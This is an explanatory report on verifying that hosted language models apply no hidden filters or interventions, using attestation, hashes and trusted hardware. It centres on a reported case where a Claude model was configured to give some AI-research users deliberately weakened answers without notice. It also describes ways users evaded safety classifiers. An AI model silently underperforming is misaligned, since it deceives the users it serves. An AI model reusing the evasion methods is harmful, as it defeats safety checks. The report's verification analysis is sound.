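# Can attestation verify that a deployed model applies no undisclosed output filter?

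## What an output filter is and what attestation proves

A hosted language model runs on a company's own computers, and other people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The served system is everything between the user's request and the answer on the screen: the model, the instructions the company adds, the programs that look for dangerous content, the rules that pick which model replies, and the code that displays the result. An output filter is one possible step in that system. It blocks, edits or replaces an answer after the model has produced it. Companies can get the same effect with steps that act before or during generation. An intervention is any step, at any stage, that changes the answer to selected requests.

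Several large developers disclose that they run such steps and roughly why. Checking that a company runs no others is much harder for a user, who sees only the final text. Attestation, meaning signed evidence about which program or model produced a result, is one proposed way to check.

### One request through a hosted chatbot

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how a certain virus enters a cell. Operators' systems vary, but the request typically goes first to an input classifier, a program that scores text for forbidden topics. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this check on Claude models covers everything the model is about to read, including files, stored memory and search results, so a block can come from text the user never typed. The operator can change the list of topics or the score at which the classifier fires. It can also apply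 different rules to different people. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the things the company is factoring in to block fewer legitimate requests. Two students could therefore send the same words and get different treatment, and each would notice a refusal if the operator chose to send one.

The system prompt comes next, which is text that the operator places ahead of the conversation and that users normally cannot read. It might set the chatbot's name and tone. One added line asking for brief answers about viruses would have much of a filter's effect without any extra program, and the student would see a fluent, slightly thin reply with nothing to compare it to. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers have ordinary commercial reasons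 to keep these prompts private.

Routing then decides which model gets the request. Fallback means sending a flagged request to another model, with or without telling the user. Anthropic's apps show a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API response names the model that replied, marks where one model's output gives way to the other's, and lists each attempt in a usage record. Later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the second model. These turns carry no marker because no model declined them, so a developer has to read the model's name and the usage record to know that the second model was used.

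Even disclosed switches are easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how some outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool. The tool recorded each switch in a separate log event and left the answer text unmarked, so the evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had been scoring. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator that tested the model before its launch, recorded fallbacks to another model on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests.

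The chosen model now writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. An operator can interfere here by changing the model's internal numbers or the pick itself, for instance by making some words less likely. The student would at most notice a worse answer, which could also have many innocent causes.

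An output classifier reads the text as the model generates it or once it is complete. If it fires halfway through a streamed answer, the student sees the text stop. If the service delivers answers whole, the student may see no sign of the interruption. For example, when a Claude model declines partway through and a second model takes over, the API drops the first model's partial text from the response, though the usage record still lists the abandoned attempt and its tokens.

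Last, the app displays the answer. It can show the answer unchanged, hide a passage, or add or omit a notice. Anthropic's apps let users turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

At every step of this path, the clear signs that something happened (the refusal code, the model's name, the notice, the entry in the usage record) come from software the operator controls. They are useful if the operator is honest, but an operator can also leave them out. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic did this with its limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5 before reversing itself.

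### A production filter that its developer describes

Anthropic has published unusually full accounts of its own classifiers, which give a fair idea of what a modern filter consists of. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" that lists forbidden and harmless topics. That first system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and attackers learned to evade both. For example, they would split a harmful question across several functions in computer code, then have the model reassemble it and reply in disguised wording, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

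Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It checks the prompt first and then the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them. Running a second language model over all traffic is expensive, so they put a much cheaper test in front of it, called a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

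p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations at the current token, W and b are the numbers learned in training the probe, and σ squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. A running average over recent tokens keeps one odd word from setting it off. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls in a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small Claude model, and combines the two raw scores:

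final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. At that rate, someone who sent twenty average requests a day would be flagged about once in a hundred days, though a virologist would be flagged far more often and most people never. The trial was a shadow deployment, which ordinarily means that the classifier scores live requests without acting on them. A filter can evidently score every conversation for a month without any effect that users could notice.

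Timing the model's responses would not help much either, because an undisclosed probe would add practically no delay. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs roughly 8 billion.

Other developers use similar components. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade at Google with two thresholds. The share of cases that score between them determines how much more compute the cascade uses than the probe alone. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and abuse detection after the fact. It also reports that it added classifiers that read activations for the earlier GPT-5.6.

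All of this is open disclosure, but it falls well short of the full rules. Anthropic names the categories that can trigger a refusal in the API, including cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Its help pages also say which model takes over for which kind of request. For Fable 5, Opus 5 takes over on biology and Opus 4.8 on offensive cybersecurity. But users do not see the exact line between an allowed question and a blocked one. Withholding it is reasonable, because people could practise getting past a published filter. But this secrecy makes verification harder, since honest and dishonest operators both have rules they won't show.

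### Safety training and separate classifiers

Refusals also come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token it is likely to produce next. In safety training, developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them, and adjust the weights until it does. The model then produces a refusal token by token, like any other text. There is no separate refusal program that the developer could identify or turn off, because the tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

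A separate classifier is a program that runs alongside the model's weights. It has its own weights and threshold, and the operator can retune or remove it at any time without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company sells as two products, as configurations of one model with different safeguards. The blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports the same of the next pair. Comparing only the model weights of such a pair would show no difference, even though a biologist using both products would notice a large one.

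It is hard for users to tell whether a model refused their request or a classifier blocked it. Anthropic explains in a billing guide for developers that the two are distinct but share the code "refusal", and that a further field names the classifier responsible, though that field can be empty. Refusals also change when a company releases a new model, whether or not its filters change. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

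The distinction has already caused trouble in public. In late November 2026, customers accused Anthropic of training Claude to spoil their AI research. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic answered that the company does not lower the quality of answers to AI research questions when it serves the model. He also said it had limited Fable 5.2's AI research abilities, which he described as affecting what the model can do, not as covert sabotage. Both statements can be true. If the limit is in the weights, someone who inspected every program running beside Fable 5.2 could confirm the first statement but would learn nothing about the second.

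### Hashes, signatures and proofs

The methods for checking an operator's claims rest on a few ideas from cryptography. The simplest is the hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common method, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the string begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches. Anthropic's API uses a hash after a fallback to record which model served the conversation. It stores a hash of the conversation so far for about an hour and does not keep the messages for this purpose.

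Suppose the file contains an operator's filter rules. The operator publishes the file's hash on Monday but keeps the file secret. On Friday a regulator obtains the file, computes its hash and compares the two. If the operator has changed even one character since Monday, the hashes will differ. However, if the file could hold only a few likely texts, an outsider could hash each of them and see which one matches. The operator prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing and keeping that number secret too. The published hash is then a commitment, a short value that fixes the file's contents without revealing them. It does not show whether the served system ever loads that file.

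A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed an exact text. It doesn't prove that the text is true, since an operator can sign "we run no other filters" even when that is false.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that runs code its operator cannot silently alter. It uses a key protected by the hardware maker or cloud provider to sign a statement of what it runs, so the operator does not control the signing. The statement contains a measurement, the hash of the loaded program, which a user can compare with the hash of the program the operator claims to run. The user then has to trust the hardware maker or cloud provider instead of the operator.

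Jin and colleagues built a small system that uses these parts to let a developer prove that a known safety check, or "guardrail", had run on an AI agent's reply, while keeping the agent itself private. They then attacked their own system. Changing a line of the guardrail's code gave a different measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a byte of the signed statement broke the signature in all 100 trials, and when they changed the reply later, it no longer matched its hash in any of 100 trials.

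This is good evidence that a particular filter ran, but it offers little assurance that nothing else ran, which is what a user worried about hidden filters wants to know. The measurement covers the guardrail and the program around it. The developer's private agent loads later and is not measured, so it could contain a second, undisclosed set of rules. The experiments accessed the language model, GPT-5.1, through an outside API. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety, partly because the guardrail has to be public and a malicious developer can practise getting past it.

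A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, a woman can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, she would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row, so after twenty correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. For a language model, the statement would be something like "the weights fixed by this commitment, given this question, produce this answer". Such proofs need no trusted hardware, but they require a great deal of computation, and Jin and colleagues call them prohibitive compared with TEEs.

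Hardware attestation is evidence of which program a protected machine loaded and, if the program is written to support this, that a given answer came from it. A zero-knowledge proof is evidence that a stated computation on committed data gives a stated result. Outside testing, in which people send prompts to the service and study the replies, is evidence of how the whole served system behaved on those prompts, for those accounts, on those days. Only outside testing needs no cooperation from the operator, but its results go out of date quickly because the operator can retune a classifier at any time.

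## What the claim of no undisclosed filter means

In June 2026 Anthropic stated, deep in a long technical document, that its newest model would give some users deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Within 48 hours it apologised and promised to make the measure visible. The case is a good test for any wording of "we run no hidden filter", because the most obvious wordings would have allowed the measure.

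### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). It said that when a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would always be notified. A further measure appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures.

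This measure applied to requests about developing frontier language models. The card's examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure to train across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The user would see no notice. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) copied much of it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* the day after the launch. His excerpt includes Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

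Together, those small figures imply a much larger share for the affected organisations. If each sent an average amount of traffic, the measure would have applied to about 30 percent of their requests. Companies that build models probably send far more than the average, which would lower the share. Even at ten times the average, it would be about 3 percent, a hundred times the headline figure.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the part of the card where Anthropic gave its reasons. The company worried that Claude could speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without equal safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but written terms do little to stop the people most willing to break them, so Anthropic wanted to enforce the ban through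 the model's answers.

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the measure only afterwards, in a statement from its developer account. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. According to Anthropic, a hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, released sooner and catch very few innocent requests. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also raised national security concerns, such as Claude helping foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

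The critics' simplest objection was that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why AI research did not get a visible classifier, as other sensitive subjects did, and suspected that the company was protecting its market position. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, whom Goldman quotes, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow.

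For verification, the most important objection to the hidden measure is that it can erode trust. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi grants that the measure probably disturbed the fewest answers of any option that met Anthropic's requirements. But he argues that if the people behind 3 percent of queries start to wonder whether someone has tampered with their results, the damage is greater than from a visible downgrade in 0.3 percent of cases. Any odd answer about machine learning then looks like possible sabotage. He notes that many people online confidently claimed the true rate was far above 0.03 percent. Users had no way to check this claim.

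On Wednesday, June 10, Anthropic reversed course and said that flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction and warned that there would be more false alarms, because a visible safeguard needs a wider margin. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the added visibility but wrote that it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals.

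Anthropic then revised the card, writing in the June 11 changelog entry that it had updated the safeguards' behaviour and their description throughout. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. The entry does not repeat the old wording, but the section on the model's welfare still notes that the first version of the safeguards "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes had made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, with signs of apparent distress. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase those signs. On June 12 it suspended all access to Fable 5 after a US government export control directive.

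### Weakening an answer without filtering it

None of the three methods in the card acts on a finished answer, so none of them is an output filter.

With prompt modification, the server changes the text the model reads, like the system prompt that asks for brief answers about viruses. Anthropic did not publish any such line of its own.

A steering vector acts inside the model while it writes. At a given layer, the operator takes the activations for the current token, h, and adds a multiple of another list of the same length, v:

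h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector changes the activations. To find v, the operator can collect answers that show a trait and answers that do not, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Anthropic used a similar method in its research on "persona vectors". Steering a model with the hallucination vector made it invent information, and steering it with the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. An operator could presumably build a vector for vagueness about training infrastructure in the same way, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what its vectors contained or whether it ended up using them.

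An operator would not want to steer every answer this way, because the vector could make harmless ones worse. According to the conference tutorial *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), most safety methods of this kind first use a probe to decide whether a prompt is unsafe and add the vector only if it is, so α in the formula is zero for nearly every prompt. Anthropic's figures suggest a similar setup, with a detector that leaves more than 99.9 percent of traffic unchanged.

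Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. A server can apply the adapter to some requests and not others, so users can get answers from slightly different models under the same name.

An operator that used only these methods could truthfully promise that it runs no output filter. An outside inspector could confirm this by checking that every token the model picked reached the screen unchanged. But the promise would not help an engineer who had received deliberately mediocre training code. To be useful, a promise would have to rule out every kind of undisclosed intervention.

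Reporters also had trouble with these distinctions. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the original measure as a silent switch to a less capable model, although the card had ruled out a switch. Someone who relied on that description to test for a substituted model could have found the right model every time and wrongly concluded that the measure was not in use.

### One set of weights behind several products

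Like the later 5.1 pair, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared the same weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The launch post also announced a programme that would give biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. At least three products therefore share one file of weights but behave differently.

The differences are large where the safeguards apply. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get when attacking a browser component, Mythos 5 gained full control of the target in more than half of the test environments. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 (84.3 percent versus 88 percent) because about a fifth of its runs triggered a safeguard and were finished by Opus 4.8.

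A hash of the weights would be identical for all these products. It probably wouldn't have changed with the reversal either, since Anthropic described that as a change to the safeguards. Steering vectors and adapters can be stored in separate files, so hashing the main file would miss them. The hash is still useful because it lets a customer detect that an operator has replaced a model with a cheaper one, provided other evidence ties the hash to the running service. But it covers only one part of the served system, and in this case the hidden measure was in another part.

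### Existence, use and rule

Whether the Fable 5 measure was secret depends on the level of disclosure meant. Anthropic could reasonably say that it had published the measure on the day of release, but a researcher reading a weakened answer could reasonably reply that nobody had told her.

An operator can disclose that a measure exists, as Anthropic did in the card. It can also disclose each use of the measure, by attaching a notice to the affected answer. Finally, it can disclose the rule, meaning the exact conditions under which the measure applies and what it then does. The table compares the measures on these three kinds of disclosure.

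| Measure | Existence | Each use | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifier | In the launch post and the card | Notice to the user | Outline only |
| Limits on AI development, June 9 | In the card only | Hidden | Outline only |
| Limits on AI development, after the reversal | In the card | Notice or reason code promised | Outline only |
| A fully hidden filter | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

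Disclosing only that a limit exists helps almost nobody, because it tells every user that some answers are weaker but not which ones. An engineer debugging code from Fable 5 on June 9, for example, could not have known whether a fault came from the limit, an ordinary mistake by the model or her own badly phrased question.

Disclosing each use solves her problem but reveals part of the rule. thezvi calls the visible downgrade an "oracle" because anyone can submit a request, see whether the notice appears, change a few words and try again. Users started doing this almost at once, at least in jest. One reported that Fable 5 would help with his research on how models work internally as long as he kept mentioning safety and never wrote "improve". Operators have reasons to keep their rules secret, and notices make that harder. Anthropic described this trade-off when it warned of more false alarms.

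Notices also vary in how much information they give. "Opus 4.8 answered this" is quite informative, since the user can look up what Opus 4.8 can do or send it the same question directly. "We have limited this answer" would have accurately described the original measure, but the user still could not have judged how much was missing.

### The component, behaviour and origin claims

With these distinctions in hand, "no undisclosed filter" splits into separate claims that need different evidence.

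Under the component claim, the system is built so that, for every user, request and time, the delivered answer comes only from the disclosed steps. Undisclosed prompt modification or steering would therefore violate the claim, as would an undisclosed filter on the finished text.

Whether the component claim is true depends on what counts as disclosed. On June 9, Fable 5 failed it judged by the launch post but arguably passed judged by the system card, which mentioned the hidden measure. The claim therefore needs a definite, dated list of steps, especially since a company can rewrite the document later. The list must also be specific enough to exclude something. The system card used the phrase "methods such as", followed by three options joined with "or". Readers could tell from this what kind of thing might happen, but it did not commit Anthropic to any particular step. The component claim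 is worthless if an operator lists "additional safety measures as needed", because the operator can then hardly ever break it.

The behaviour claim is that **the service withholds nothing from any user, on any request, at any time, beyond what the operator has disclosed**. Withholding is hard to identify because a poor answer can also come from a poor model, so a checker needs something to compare the answer with. For Fable 5, the natural comparison would have been the same weights answering the same question with the measure switched off. Anthropic could run that comparison, but an ordinary customer could not.

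A service can satisfy either of these claims and fail the other. The shadow classifier that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live Claude traffic scored conversations without changing any answer. If an operator ran one without listing it, the component claim would be false, but the behaviour claim could still be true. Conversely, if Anthropic had trained the limit on Fable 5.2's AI research abilities into the weights without disclosing it, the list of components could have been complete while users still got less than they had been led to expect. An operator can also make the behaviour claim false without adding a component, by retuning a disclosed classifier to block more than its published description suggests.

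Perhaps no developer can assert the behaviour claim in full. According to thezvi, every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users cannot see, and developers often do not understand what their own training has inhibited. If he is right, even an honest company can promise only that it knows of nothing else it withholds. That promise is weaker, and it concerns the company's knowledge, which is harder to inspect than its servers.

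The origin claim is that **the model's refusals come from the safety training its developer describes**. For Fable 5, the card describes training meant to bring the model's behaviour into line with Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. If the model declines to design a chip and politely explains why, the refusal might come from that training, from additional training that the company never mentioned, or from a steering vector that pushes the model towards refusing. The model's explanation could be identical in all three cases.

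An operator could meet the component and behaviour claims and still fail the origin claim. It might run no extra steps and publish an accurate list of the subjects its model refuses, but misdescribe the training that produced the refusals. Adapters make the boundary less clear, because training produces an adapter but a rule on the server decides who gets it. A developer making the origin claim has to describe that rule too. Even then, the claim would not settle Lambert's suspicion about motives, because a company can accurately describe training that it did for commercial reasons.

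### Why absence is hard to prove

When Anthropic announced the reversal, it promised customers, "You will see this every time it happens." But the notices come from Anthropic's own software, so a missing notice does not show that nothing happened. thezvi mentions critics who did not trust that Anthropic had stopped the hidden measure, and the promise alone could not settle their doubts.

The difficulty is partly a matter of logic. Compare these two statements:

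- Step S ran: there is at least one request that S processed.
- No hidden step ran: for every user, every request, every moment and every step X that is not on the list, X did not affect the answer.

One trustworthy record is enough to establish that S ran, and the signed guardrail that Jin and colleagues built produces such a record. A single counterexample refutes the claim that no hidden step ran, but many cases without one do not prove it. Similarly, a shop receipt shows that someone bought a coat, but to show that he bought nothing else all year, he would need complete statements from all his accounts and some assurance that he has no others.

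Each "every" in that statement would have been hard to verify in June. The measure on Fable 5 depended on the subject of the request, so someone could have asked for a million recipes and received no altered answers. Even a random sample of real traffic would have contained only about one affected request in 3,300. A tester at a typical organisation might never have sent a request that triggered the measure, however long she used the service. Anthropic announced its change of policy a day after launch, so a perfect audit on Tuesday might have described a system that the company was about to replace.

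The most awkward part of the claim is "every step X". Checking a service for a particular program is a limited task, because the inspector knows what to look for. But a user worried about hidden interventions wants assurance about programs nobody has told her about, including kinds she has not thought of. Before June 9, for example, few customers would have thought to ask whether Anthropic was adding vectors to the model's activations. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

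There are broadly two ways to support such a claim. People can sample the service's behaviour and work out how much undisclosed withholding they could have missed. This puts an upper limit on the rate of withholding, but the limit is never zero. Alternatively, the operator can show that the system could not include an unlisted step, by accounting for everything between the user's request and the response on screen. This would support the component claim directly, but it would support the behaviour claim only as far as people know what the listed steps do. The origin claim also needs evidence about training.

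Accounting for everything becomes more manageable if each answer comes with its own proof. A user usually needs to know only that the answer to her question came from the listed steps and nothing else. If the service attached a proof of that to every reply, she could check each one as it arrived and treat a missing proof as a warning. The proof would have to cover the code that assembles the prompt, the code that computes the activations, the weights together with any adapter, and whatever displays the text. A proof covering only the main weights and the classifiers could have accompanied every weakened answer from Fable 5 and passed every check.

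## Hardware attestation of the code that serves the model

A trusted execution environment can attach to each answer a signed statement of which program produced it. This comes close to the per-answer proof a worried user would want. How much she can conclude from it depends on what outsiders can learn about the program and what the operator can secretly feed into it.

### One attested answer, step by step

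Jin and colleagues describe the procedure in a notation that suits any service of this kind. A public program f takes a user's request x and a secret input s, which the operator supplies, and returns an answer:

r = f(x, s)

In the example of the student who asked how a virus enters a cell, x is her question, r is the reply, and the secret s might be the model's weights.

When the operator starts f, the hardware loads it into an isolated area called an enclave and computes a hash of it, the measurement m. When the student's question x arrives, f computes the reply r, hashes the two together as d = Hash(x, r), and passes d to the hardware. The hardware then signs a document containing m and d. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the company behind the platform, such as Amazon or Intel.

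The student's software checks the signature against that company's published certificates. It compares m with the hash of a copy of f that she, or someone she trusts, has examined. It also hashes her question together with the reply she received and compares the result with d. If everything matches, she knows that this exact program gave this reply to this question on genuine hardware.

However, the hardware signs whatever value f passes to it as d, without checking that value. If f contained a line that cut two paragraphs from the reply before hashing it, the signature would still be valid, m would be the true hash of f, and d would match the shortened text. The student can rule this out only by reading f or relying on someone who has.

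An operator might also try to present an old statement, made when the machine ran different software, as a current one. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, prevent this with a nonce, as is usual. The person checking sends this fresh random number and the hardware includes it in what it signs, so an earlier statement fails the check.

Duddu and He also reduce the cost of signing every answer. In their system, software inside the TEE creates its own signing key, the hardware attests that key once, and the key then signs each answer. Another of their methods covers a whole batch with one hardware signature. Suppose four people receive answers whose hashes are L_A, L_B, L_C and L_D. The hardware signs only the combined value:

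Hash(Hash(L_A, L_B), Hash(L_C, L_D))

The third person hashes her own answer to get L_C. The service also sends her L_D and Hash(L_A, L_B), so she can recompute the combined value without seeing anyone else's text.

### What Proof-of-Guardrail costs and proves

Jin and colleagues built their prototype around an open-source agent called OpenClaw running in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tried it with two public guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web. The prototype's checks detected every change they simulated. The guardrails and replies took 25 to 38 percent longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. Producing the signed statement took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The enclave machine cost 18.5 times as much as the ordinary server (19.2 cents an hour versus about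 one cent), mainly because the enclave has to hold all of the guardrail's software in memory.

That multiple is high partly because the comparison machine is cheap. A company that serves a language model already pays for expensive GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, with and without a TEE. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced the number of tokens per second by under 3 percent and increased the time to the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, it reduced tokens per second by about 15 percent. The largest models run across many GPUs, so their figures could differ, but cost doesn't look like the main obstacle.

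The prototype shows why proving that a known filter ran is comparatively easy. The guardrail is part of f, and every message to or from the developer's private agent passes through it. Anyone can confirm that no reply leaves without a check by following one path through f's public code, without knowing anything about the agent.

To confirm that no other filter ran, a reader would also have to know what the unmeasured agent and the outside model did to the reply before the guardrail checked it. The program f can prove that it called the genuine API, but not what happened there. If a paragraph was removed at either point, the guardrail would approve the shortened reply, and the student would still receive a valid proof of that check.

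### What the secret input may contain

How much of this gap remains depends on whether the secret s that f accepts is the model's weights alone, the weights and a hidden prompt, or arbitrary code.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, shows how the weights could be the only secret. A general-purpose loader in the enclave decrypts a model, runs it on the user's request and returns the output. The loader's code is not confidential, and it must not contain any of the developer's secrets, because people could extract them by reverse-engineering it. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only after checking the enclave's signed statement, so the developer knows that only the agreed loader can read the weights.

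In this arrangement, f contains every step except the model's own arithmetic, and anyone can inspect it. It would have to include the system prompt, the rule for picking each token and any classifier. If f has no code that edits a finished reply or adds a steering vector, then neither step took place inside the enclave. This supports the component claim while letting the operator keep its weights secret.

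The term "weights" has to include any adapter, because an operator who could load different weights for different customers might give some of them an adapter that others don't get. Duddu and He hash the weights, including the adapter, and have the TEE sign the hash. Users can then compare hashes with each other.

A more serious problem is that Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want to keep secret the model's architecture, which they define as the order and layout of its mathematical operations. A probe is a weighted sum of activations and steering is an addition, so an operator that chose the operations in secret could include both and call the result a model. The loader would run it, and m would stay the same. The component claim therefore requires the architecture to be public, or at least open to an independent inspector.

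A model with a public architecture can still have hidden limits. In a standard language model, many layers compute weighted sums of the activations and, where a sum is large enough, add a matching vector to them. This is very similar to a probe that switches on a steering vector, and training can produce it without anyone adding a component. The weights-only case therefore supports the component claim but provides little evidence about the behaviour or origin claims.

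The operator may also keep its system prompt secret. Duddu and He allow for this by having the operator publish a commitment to the prompt, which users can check against the signed statement for each answer. Users can then confirm that they all received the same prompt and that it hasn't changed since the operator published the commitment. But they still don't know whether the prompt sets the chatbot's name or asks for vague answers about viruses. An operator could make the component claim true by listing "a system prompt" among its components, without telling users what the prompt does. To show them, it would have to reveal the prompt, or let somebody test it inside a TEE and publish signed results, as the projects Attestable Audits and PAL*M do for properties of models.

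If the secret input is arbitrary code, as with the private agent in Proof-of-Guardrail, attestation does not support the component claim at all. Jin and colleagues warn that such an agent might even bypass the public guardrail if f let it run commands inside the enclave. They suggest accepting only prompt text from the developer, which would turn this into the hidden-prompt case.

All three cases produce the same kind of document, with a valid signature and a matching measurement. Only someone who has read f can tell which kind of secret it accepts.

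An attested service can still edit its answers. Duddu and He's system, which lets people query private data, includes an output filter. One model checks each answer for sensitive details, and another rewrites the answer if the first finds any. The TEE signs a separate statement for each step, so a user who receives all the statements can tell that a rewrite took place. This is quite a good design to copy for addressing hidden filters, because the service discloses both that the filter exists and each time it is used.

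### From published source to measured program

People read source code, but the hardware measures the compiled program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one party controls the compilation, the others can't be sure that party hasn't added something the source doesn't show. An operator could publish a clean version of f, compile another version with a filter in it, and give the public the hash of the second.

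A reproducible build lets others check that the program built for the service came from the published source. Anyone who compiles that source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file, and so the same hash, which they can compare with the hash of the service's program. This is difficult because software typically passes through several stages. A compiler turns the source into a program, another tool packs the program into a container with the files it needs, and a third turns the container into an enclave image. Every stage has to give identical results, and something as small as a recorded date can change the hash.

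Where a build isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or relying on a program that an independent group has built and checked. They also recommend putting as little outside software in the enclave as possible. Newer TEEs make that advice hard to follow. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, early TEEs had little memory and needed purpose-built programs, whereas confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual computer, can run ordinary software. This makes it practical to run a language model in one, but the measurement then covers an entire operating system, and someone has to inspect all of it.

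Finally, the operator must have no other way to change what f does. A remote login or a debugging mode would let staff alter f after the hardware had measured it. If f reads its list of blocked topics from a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover, the operator can also add a topic without changing m. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, a guide for customers of its attested service, describes what they can check. The evidence shows whether debugging is off, and it covers a read-only file system and a policy that lets only approved containers and processes run.

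### Apple's public log

Checking one version of f isn't enough, because operators often release new versions. A user also needs to know that the version answering her isn't one made specially for her. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that addresses this with a public log. The service, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

Apple adds the measurement of all code that runs on these servers to a public, append-only log, so outsiders would notice if it removed an entry. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers with a measurement in the log can read it. To run a filtered version for one person, Apple would have to enter that version in the log, or the person's device would not send requests to it. Apple also left out remote logins and interactive debugging, and the servers can't load new code while running.

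A version appears in the log before outsiders can examine it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A new filter could in principle run for weeks before an outsider could find it, although Apple could not later deny having run that version. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to work largely from compiled programs. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let them check the log's consistency, start up a release on their own Mac and modify it. These tools run demonstration models, so they are better suited to studying the code than how Apple's real model replies.

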